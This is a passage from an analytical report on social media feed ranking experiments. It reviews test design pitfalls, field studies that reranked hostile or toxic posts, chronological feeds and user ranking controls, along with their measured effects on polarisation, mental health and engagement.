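Past records can also mislead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) screened behaviors that might serve as proxies for retention. It found that saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading. But people with more free time may both save more items and return more often. If so, a ranking that encourages saving won't necessarily increase retention. In a 21-month advertising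 experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

Workshop participants found it hard to improve on the simplest stand-in for a long-term outcome, which is the same outcome measured over a short period. This measure works for most changes, but it fell at first when Facebook cut notifications. For a change meant to improve quality, the team should check its stand-in against at least a few long experiments of the same kind, because a measure that works for notifications may fail for ranking.

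A short-term stand-in can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams try to raise it. One participant described a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* that average engagement can hide the loss of users. If 1,000 people each spend 30 minutes a day on a service, the total is 30,000 minutes. If a change drives away 50 of them and the rest spend 31 minutes, the average among remaining users rises, but the total falls to 29,450. The team should therefore count everyone it assigned to each group, including those who never returned.

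### Picking the best of many tests

Suppose a team tests 100 sets of weights, none of which has any real effect, with 1,570 users in each group. By chance, the best one will appear to improve the outcome by about 0.09 SD. If the team launches it and reports that figure, the reported gain is entirely due to chance. Estimates of real improvements are inflated in the same way, because a set of weights is more likely to come first if luck helped it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

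The remedy is to split the users, choose the winner with one half of the data, and measure its effect with the other half, where chance results could not have influenced the choice. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also suggests combining the results of many experiments for a steadier estimate. A long holdout is another check. If a team's launches supposedly added 10% to satisfaction over a year, but users with all the changes are only 3% more satisfied than the holdout, the individual results were probably inflated or short-lived.

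Luck can also make a stand-in metric look more predictive than it is. A group that happens to contain keener users will score higher in both the first week and the sixth month, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, this creates a false link between the two measures. Here too, it helps to split each experiment in half and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other.

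### When the groups affect each other

These comparisons assume that one person's ranking doesn't affect anyone else, which is seldom true on a social network. If people with the new ranking share fewer angry posts, their friends with the old one will see fewer too. Suppose launching the change for everyone would cut hostile posts in a typical feed from 10 a day to 6. In a test, people with the new ranking might see 7 and their friends 9. The measured difference would be 2 posts a day, half the true effect of 4.

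A platform can reduce this interference by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same ranking. The test then needs more users, because friends resemble each other and each one adds less new information. With clusters of 50 people and a correlation of 0.02 between members, the required number of users roughly doubles.

Even with clusters, creators who change their style in response to the new ranking also change what the control group sees. An author has little reason to post fewer insults if only 1% of readers have a ranking that demotes insults, and may change only when the platform moves everybody to it. A platform could launch the change in a few countries first, though an election in one of them could distort the comparison. Stray and colleagues expect a ranking that reduces polarisation to have a larger effect once everyone has it, partly because creators would adapt, but their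 design could not test this.

### Testing without the platform

Outside researchers can run a randomised test with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers install and that can alter the pages they visit. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one on X to change how much hostile political content people saw:

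1. When a participant opens the feed, X sends a batch of 35 items, and the extension intercepts it before the page displays it.
2. The researchers' server picks out the political posts and has a language model check each one for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes.
3. In the version that reduces exposure, the server moves down every post with at least four of them. The distance is the post's position times its score times 10, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 drops 200 places.
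4. The page displays the new order, sometimes with a short survey among the posts.

The process takes about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control group's feed goes through the same steps, but the server returns the original order, so both groups wait the same amount of time. Piccardi and colleagues left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days to get a baseline. They also ran a pilot with 70 people to work out how many participants they needed.

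The method works only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. If half of someone's viewing is on a phone, the extension reaches only the other half. If that halves the effect, the test would need four times as many people. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* suggests asking participants about their phone use, or comparing the likes the extension recorded with all the likes on their accounts.

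Volunteers may also differ from other users. On one of the two recruitment services that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening and 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. The main reason the others didn't was an unsuitable device or browser. The researchers then excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. That made an effect easier to detect, but the result doesn't directly apply to people who see little politics.

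X's own ranking keeps running while the extension reorders the feed. If the extension moves hostile posts down and participants react to fewer of them, X may start sending fewer. The measured effect then combines the researchers' ranking with X's response to it.

The extension also cannot promote a post that the platform never sent. Milli and colleagues faced the same limit when they reordered about twenty tweets per person. To increase exposure to hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues added news from a list of 95 outlets in one of their rankings.

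## What field experiments with reranked feeds have found

Between July 2024 and September 2025, researchers ran four experiments that changed what Americans saw in their social media feeds. Three used browser extensions and one used feeds that the researchers built, so none needed a platform's cooperation. Two measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

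### Moving hostile posts down or up

In an experiment on X published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the other party. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes: dislike of the other party, general distrust, reluctance to mix with opponents, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, biased judgement of political facts, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, and support for political violence. About one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds met this definition.

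The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension altered feeds for the last seven. The 1,256 people who completed it were all Democrats or Republicans, and the researchers had told them to use X every day and only in a web browser. Of these, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down, and the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The other 529 were in a test that added hostile posts matching the reader's politics, and the treatment group saw 23% more.

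The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (−4.79 to −0.17). Each interval only just excludes zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. People did not seem to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

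Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Adding roughly four hostile posts a day changed feelings about as much as removing fifteen, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which change had the larger effect per post.

Short surveys inside the feed recorded people's emotions as they scrolled. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points and their sadness 3.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more rated their anger 5.1 points and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. When the final survey asked about emotions over the whole week, the differences were no longer significant, so the effect on mood was probably brief. Nobody measured warmth again later, so that change may have been brief too.

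### Five rankings tested together

Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of changes for longer. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in five treatment groups. They chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition judged by experts.

| Ranking | People | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moved up posts and comments that show reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal experience |
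| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political and social posts with others likely to interest both parties |
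| Add News | 1,444 | Added news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of a person's daily posts |
| Control | 2,729 | Left the platform's order alone |

These groups add up to 9,709, the number of people with data from the extension. The study's usual figure of 9,386 counts only those who also completed the first survey.

Both "Uprank" rankings used Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for qualities such as insult or compassion. They only reordered the posts the platform had sent, moving the average post by about 30% of the length of the list. For each post, the version that demoted toxic posts took the average of the positive scores and subtracted half the average for toxicity and half the average for divisive rhetoric.

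Challenging Stereotypes used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find posts such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans. It also looked for posts in which a source the reader usually agrees with says something the reader would disagree with, or the reverse. Add News took half its stories from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right, then matched them to topics the reader already saw.

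Diverse Approval was the ranking closest to the bridging described earlier. A smaller OpenAI model predicted each party's rating of a post, and the post qualified if both predicted ratings were at least 3 out of 5. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's ratings, so a poor result for this ranking could be due to inaccurate predictions as easily as to a flaw in the approach.

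The results below are differences from the control group. Polarisation and reported experiences are in standard deviations (SD), and time is in minutes a day. Results in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
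| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. According to Stray and colleagues, this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. Only about half of the narrowing came from people becoming warmer towards the other party, and the rest came from people becoming cooler towards their own.

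The rankings had no detectable effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

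### How firm the polarisation result is

Stray and colleagues found significant effects on three of their ten primary outcomes: polarisation, reported experiences and time on the platforms. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more significant results would occur only about 1% of the time. The three results are therefore unlikely to all be due to chance, but any one of them could be. A strict correction for ten outcomes requires a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the rankings had no effect) below 0.005. The worsening of reported experiences meets that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, does not.

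The 1.5-degree figure is weaker still. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1. The index is therefore the better result to cite, with the degrees as an illustration.

The main estimate pools all five rankings, but no platform can adopt their average, and only two of them significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The estimates for the other three were also reductions. However, all five rankings are compared with the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had its own. If the control group happened to become more polarised for an unrelated reason, every ranking would appear to reduce polarisation.

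Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. These early departures can't have biased the comparison, since everyone's feed stayed in its normal order for at least 14 days after they signed up. But they do make the participants less typical, as does the 62% share who were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Later losses are more worrying, because only 3,739 people answered the final survey, far short of the researchers' best-case hope of about 12,000. Dropout was even across the groups, but differences between the groups in why people left could still distort the result.

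"Six months" also overstates how long the altered feeds had been running when people answered the surveys. The estimate combines a survey just before the November election with one in January. At the first survey, three of the rankings had run for about a month on X and Reddit and only one or two weeks on Facebook. By January, the longest-running rankings had run for a little over four months. Stray and colleagues think they measured the effect after it had settled, because users typically adjust to a ranking change in about three months. Their interpretation is plausible for the January answers but not for the earlier ones.

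Much of the effect may also have come from X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not statistically significant. This group was smaller, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the experiment doesn't establish that reranking Facebook and Reddit alone would reduce polarisation.

Google Jigsaw partly funded the two rankings that use its software, one of which was among the two successes, and two Jigsaw employees are among the paper's authors. Jigsaw had little opportunity to influence the result, because the researchers assigned people at random, registered in advance the outcomes they would measure, and left the data analysis to people who worked elsewhere. Still, the researchers chose these two rankings outside the competition, and an independent team should repeat the test before a platform relies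 on the result.

### Less toxic feeds and how people experience them

The experience index in Stray and colleagues' experiment is based on whether, in the past two weeks, people had felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. Stray and colleagues describe the fall in the index as an increase in negative experiences, though a loss of positive ones would lower it too. Two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the fall. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and the news during an election campaign may have been unpleasant to read. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation about as much as Add News without significantly lowering the index.

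A study on Bluesky found that people liked a calmer feed. Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers controlled the whole ranking instead of rearranging what a platform had sent. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how a team led by William Brady recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The team randomly assigned each person to use an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The diversified feed showed posts from extremely frequent posters lower down, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

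Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxic content and less content expressing outrage than the engagement ranking, and its users judged other people's standards more accurately. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky more.

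Because the diversified feed made three changes at once, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from limiting very frequent posters. Brady's explanation is reasonable, since a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, but a feed that only demoted toxic posts might have done as well. Northwestern University doesn't say how large the improvements were. It acknowledges that Bluesky's users lean left, so they may meet fewer political opponents there, and their arguments may differ from those on X or Facebook. The hostility result concerns what people thought of others in their network, while Piccardi and Stray measured people's own feelings.

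Removing toxic posts altogether had a much less welcome result. In a University of Warwick working paper, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that at least a third of human raters would call them toxic. Toxic content fell from 7.75% to 0.05% of the posts and comments people saw. One wave ran during the 2024 election campaign and another between May and September 2025. The researchers could analyse data from 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled.

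After six weeks, people with the filter had worse mental health than the control group. An index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 SD. On the standard questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%. For comparison, the researchers cite a trial in which access to Headspace, a meditation app, improved a similar index by 0.46 SD in four weeks. The filter's effect was about a third as large, in the opposite direction.

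Half the control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, which was a good check on whether missing content of any kind unsettles people. This group's mental health didn't deteriorate, and the filter's effect compared with this group alone was 0.20 SD. People with the filter were also no more likely to say that their experience of social media had changed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, though only the second wave answered those questions at six weeks. The mental-health effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than around people they know. On Facebook and X, toxic political posts favoured the reader's own side three or four times as often as the other side. Readers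 learn what their own circle cares about from a friend's rude post about a shared cause, and the filter removed that information. However, the comparisons by feed and platform are between different kinds of people, and the researchers did not randomise who had more friends in their feed.

The result needs to be replicated. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more, and if the real effect is smaller, a significant result would almost certainly exaggerate it. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that earlier experiments found that leaving Facebook for several weeks improved well-being by only 0.06 to 0.09 SD. Jigsaw also partly funded this experiment, although the findings are unfavorable to filtering with its software.

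The result is also hard to reconcile with the other experiments. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people felt less angry and sad while scrolling. In the five-ranking experiment, the ranking that demoted toxic posts barely changed well-being, and its margin of error excludes a decline of more than about 0.05 SD. That team used a short questionnaire about good spirits and restful sleep, which may miss some symptoms of anxiety. Demotion and removal could also have different effects. People who keep scrolling can still reach a demoted post, and constructive posts took the vacant places, while the Warwick filter removed toxic posts and comments completely. Until someone compares the two directly, the evidence for demotion is better than the evidence for removal.

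### Why the effects differ in size

| What changed | Platform | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile political posts moved down or up | X | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Five rankings that favoured constructive posts or added news | Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 | 3 to 5 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees narrower |
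| Frequent posters and toxic posts moved down, constructive posts moved up | Bluesky | 2,000 in three groups | 8 weeks | Less toxic content, more enjoyment after the election |
| Toxic posts and comments hidden | Facebook, X, Reddit | 664 | 6 weeks | Symptoms of anxiety and depression up 0.15 SD |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from the X experiment and suggest that this kind of research may be producing replicable results. Both effects are in the same direction, but the 2.1 degrees measures only extra warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes cooler feelings towards people's own party. If the thermometer followed the same pattern as the wider index, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees in their study, a third of the effect on X.

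Exposure probably explains much of the difference. Participants in the X experiment had the site open on screen for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the extension removed nearly all the hostile posts they would otherwise have seen. Participants in the five-ranking experiment spent about eight and a half minutes a day actively using all three platforms on a computer. Anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer could take part, so many participants saw much of their content on a phone, where the extension couldn't change it. The X experiment also excluded people who saw little politics.

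Which content a ranking targets also seems to matter. In 2020, researchers working with Meta removed most reshared posts from some people's feeds and demoted posts from like-minded sources in others. Neither change detectably affected polarisation. Like-minded sources publish friendly posts as well as hostile ones, so demoting them all is an imprecise way to reduce hostility. In the X experiment, colder feelings towards the other party were associated with exposure to three of the eight attitudes: dislike of that party, opposition to cooperation, and biased judgement of facts. The researchers explored this link after seeing the data, so it is better treated as a suggestion about what to demote than as a finding.

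All of these effects are small compared with the average change of 5.4 degrees that Stray and colleagues cite from a review of attempts to reduce polarisation. Most of those attempts were single exercises, and the review expresses doubt that the effects would last or that anyone could deliver the exercises to a whole population. A ranking change reaches every user and can stay in place, which is the best argument for accepting a smaller effect.

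### Would the effect be larger for a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues expect that it would. They give three reasons, and the evidence for each is different.

The argument about phones is the strongest. If half of people's viewing was on phones and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, changing both phone and computer feeds would double the effect to about 3 degrees. That is still modest compared with a gap of 40 degrees, and it assumes that people respond to phone feeds as they do to computer feeds.

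The other two reasons are that friends influence each other's feeds and that authors adapt to the ranking, and a small test mostly misses both effects. The researchers support the first by citing evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising content.

For the second, Facebook's experience in 2018 shows that political parties do adapt, but not that they would become more constructive. A party could learn to put an attack inside a personal story, which Perspective would score highly, while keeping the attack mild enough to avoid the toxicity penalty. If this became common, the ranking would lose some of the effect it had in the experiment, when no author was writing to suit it.

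Side effects could also change with scale. In the Warwick experiment, people with the filter missed arguments that their friends could still see. They might feel less left out if nobody saw those arguments, or even lonelier if their friends posted less. Nobody has tested any of these rankings on a whole platform, or even on all users in one country, so the larger effect is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, and a company shouldn't count it among the expected benefits.

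### Did engagement fall?

Reranking reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit. On X, time spent rose under some rankings and fell sharply under one. The five-ranking experiment provides the best evidence because it recorded active use for months. In its pooled results, time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, about 7% of average use on a computer, and by 0.20 minutes on Reddit, about 11%. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, also about 11%. Across all three platforms together, people spent 0.19 fewer minutes a day, a drop of about 2% that is significant only at the 10% level.

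The pooled figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but on every platform they match the combined results for the two Perspective rankings to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the five rankings gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. Until the authors explain the match, it is safer to rely on the results for each ranking than on the pooled figures.

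On X, the ranking that demoted toxic posts increased time spent by 16%, while Diverse Approval cut it by 17%. More time isn't always a good sign, because people may have to scroll further to find what they came for. But likes, shares and similar actions on X also rose by about a quarter under the ranking that demoted toxic posts, which suggests that people found more to react to. X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing how much these people used the platform. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one even for its own business.

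Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, posts, replies, likes or reshares, and expect any effect to be small, but the study was too small to rule out larger ones. With fewer hostile posts in their feeds, people liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% (a 16% fall) and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74% (a 38% fall), though these differences could be due to chance. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts as a whole drew more than other kinds. Replacing a hostile post with a moderate one on the same subject may therefore reduce engagement less than replacing it with something unpolitical.

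On Bluesky, people posted, liked and shared about as much with each of the three feeds. This result is weaker evidence about large platforms, because the researchers built the engagement ranking themselves and hadn't spent years tuning it. The Warwick team didn't study engagement, but its members had found in an earlier experiment that toxic content increases engagement, and that some people whose extension hid toxic content spent more time on other sites.

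Lost use would probably lead Facebook to reject all the rankings tested except Diverse Approval, which had no clear effect on Facebook use but didn't detectably reduce polarisation either. The company weakened its "bad for the world" demotion because people opened the app less often, so it is unlikely to accept a 7% drop in time spent. X has a much better reason to try the ranking that demotes toxic posts, because it reduced polarisation, increased use of X, and had no clear effect on how people rated their experience. X would have to repeat the test on phones and measure advertising revenue and how many users stay, since none of the four experiments measured either.

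## Offering users another feed

A platform that won't change its ranking for everyone can still let people choose a different one. Users who don't choose keep the engagement ranking. The platform can offer a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using predicted scores. It can let people adjust the ranking through buttons, settings or written instructions. It can also allow middleware, which is third-party software that ranks or filters the platform's posts for the user.

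### The 2020 election experiments

The best evidence on chronological feeds on Meta's platforms comes from an experiment around the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranking.

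As noted earlier, people with the chronological feed used Facebook 20% less and Instagram 10% less. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

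However, the control group's ranking was not Facebook's normal one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who had not reported these changes, had found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

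If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and were in force throughout the experiment, a ranked feed without them would still have had 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than a chronological feed of the same length, compared with 41% fewer with them.

This is only a rough guide, because the fall began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge in election rumours could also have hidden part of the changes' effect. The public still doesn't know when Meta introduced most of the changes or what each one did. The experiment also can't show how a chronological feed's effect on attitudes compares with that of the ranking Facebook uses in ordinary times.

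### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, run in the summer of 2023 without the platform's help. The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

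Some people started on each feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with significant results in bold.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people, including controls) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people, including controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
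| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though that comparison included three times as many people.

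Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists, and some people new to it began following conservative activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried the ranking than for people who had not. People who switch the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to, so it continues to affect what they see.

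The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, or about ten people in a group of roughly 280. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest; for instance, they may want more control and react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they had no measure of personality.

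If the explanation is right, the 2020 experiments could not have detected this kind of influence, because they only switched the ranking off. It would also mean that a chronological feed helps most when people start with it. A platform that offers one to existing users should also invite them to review the accounts they follow.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, although Piccardi's team did change it on the same platform by moving hostile posts. The most likely reason is that a chronological feed doesn't target hostility. It removes the ranking's effects, good and bad, and includes every insult posted by an account the user follows.

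### What a chronological feed rewards

Newest-first order favours the accounts that post most. If someone follows 50 accounts, and 49 post once a day while one posts 40 times, that one account supplies 40 of the day's 89 posts, or 45% of the feed. X's ranking counters this by lowering the scores of an author's later posts, but a strictly chronological feed can't do so because it doesn't use scores. Newest-first order also favours authors who post just before their followers are likely to look.

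Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in chronological feeds on X, but only 11.3% in ranked ones. Part of the difference may be because newsrooms post all day and chronological feeds favour frequent posters. Many people would welcome that bias when it brings them more news, but spammers can exploit it too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists "spammy" posting among the known drawbacks of chronological feeds, along with more exposure to harmful content and a tendency for users to switch back. It adds that the format makes no sense for services such as Netflix and Spotify, where the newest item is rarely the one people want.

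To keep frequent posters from filling the feed, the platform can show one post from each followed account before it shows a second from any of them. The feed is then no longer strictly chronological, but it still uses no predictions and users can easily understand it.

### Few people leave the default

When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was X's default. A substantial minority, 24%, had chosen the chronological feed, but the participants were active users, and those who had chosen it were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. An optional feed may therefore miss many of the people whom the default ranking serves worst.

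An optional feed does little to reduce exposure across a platform if few people choose it. Suppose 5% of users choose a feed that halves the number of hostile posts they see. If they had been seeing as many as everyone else, exposure across the platform falls by 2.5%. Changing the default so that everyone sees 10% fewer would achieve four times that reduction without requiring anyone to find a setting.

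Companies have little reason to promote an alternative feed. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for a long period. By November 2021, the group was receiving about 38% fewer impressions a day, a figure cited in *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but a company can comply while keeping the engagement ranking as the default.

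Where platforms offer these controls makes some difference. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes existing controls as limited and little used, and recommends offering them when people sign up or after a major update instead of burying them in settings. It also recommends letting people act on a whole topic, such as by muting all weight-loss content, as well as on single posts.

### Buttons and mute lists

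Some people want a personalised feed without its worst features, so platforms also offer controls over the ranking. X lets users mute words and mark posts "not interested". Meta has begun to let Facebook users describe what they want in their own words.

These controls work differently. Muting a word is a rule, so the platform can hide every post that contains it, though posts on the same subject without the word still get through. A tap on "not interested" is evidence for a model, which has to infer whether the user disliked the author, the subject, the tone or seeing the post again. On X, the other predictions in the score can then outweigh this one. The button can therefore work as the engineers intended and still not remove the subject the user had in mind.

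Users disagree about how well the buttons work. Among the 15 people El Malki and colleagues interviewed, one said that marking posts on Twitter made no difference, and another said the same of "show less of this" on Bluesky. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but found that "not interested" worked well on Twitter. In another set of interviews, a user complained that the effect wore off and that one mistake brought the same topic back.

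These are impressions, and a feed changes from week to week whatever the user presses. A fair test needs a comparison:

1. List pairs of topics that appear about equally often in an account's feed.
2. In each pair, choose one topic at random and press "not interested" on its posts.
3. Treat posts on the other topic as before.
4. Count both topics over the following weeks, and repeat the test on many accounts.

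If the topic whose button was pressed falls from 10 posts a week to 6 while the paired topic falls from 10 to 8, the button accounts for about two of the four posts lost. Continuing the count for a month or two would show whether the effect lasts.

### Choosing among 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious control, a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values such as wisdom, humour or tolerance. They began with 145 values from six published lists, three from general psychology and three about social media and recommender systems. They removed any that a reader couldn't identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, leaving 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, leaving 78.

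The extension works in four steps:

1. The user chooses which values to see more or less of and sets a weight for each, from −1 to 1.
2. The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's "For You" feed.
3. A language model from OpenAI rates each post on each chosen value as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).
4. The extension sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings.

The whole process takes five to ten seconds. Like other browser extensions, Alexandria can only reorder the posts that X has already sent.

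The researchers checked the model against human ratings for 12 of the values. It agreed with people 81% of the time about whether a value was present, ranging from 69% to 100% depending on the value. Its ratings of strength were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were. This is accurate enough to change the character of a feed, but many individual posts will be in the wrong place.

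In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to a single list of values. However, everyone tried the single list first, so practice may explain some of the preference. The researchers then gave 257 people either the full library or one list and let them adjust their feeds for ten minutes. Those with the library set weights for an average of about 38 values, nearly half the total, and 32% of them used even the least popular value.

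Among people given a single list, 84 named values they wanted but couldn't find. The library contained a match for 55 of these requests, though the two researchers who judged the matches agreed only moderately. Requests without a match included wealth and "queerness".

These results show that people will use a long list of values, but not that their feeds get better. The recognition test in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives a reason to doubt that they do. People who had adjusted one value picked out their own feed 73% of the time, but those who had adjusted more did so only 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Someone who sets 38 weights may feel in control without being able to see what most of them do. A platform could offer a few values at first and show which posts move up or down as each weight changes.

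### Describing a feed in words

Bonsai, the system El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, replaces sliders with plain language. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of instructions, such as "never show" or "strongly prefer". The user can edit both. The system then collects up to 100 posts from each source. The model scores every post from 0 to 10 against the instructions and removes any that score 0.

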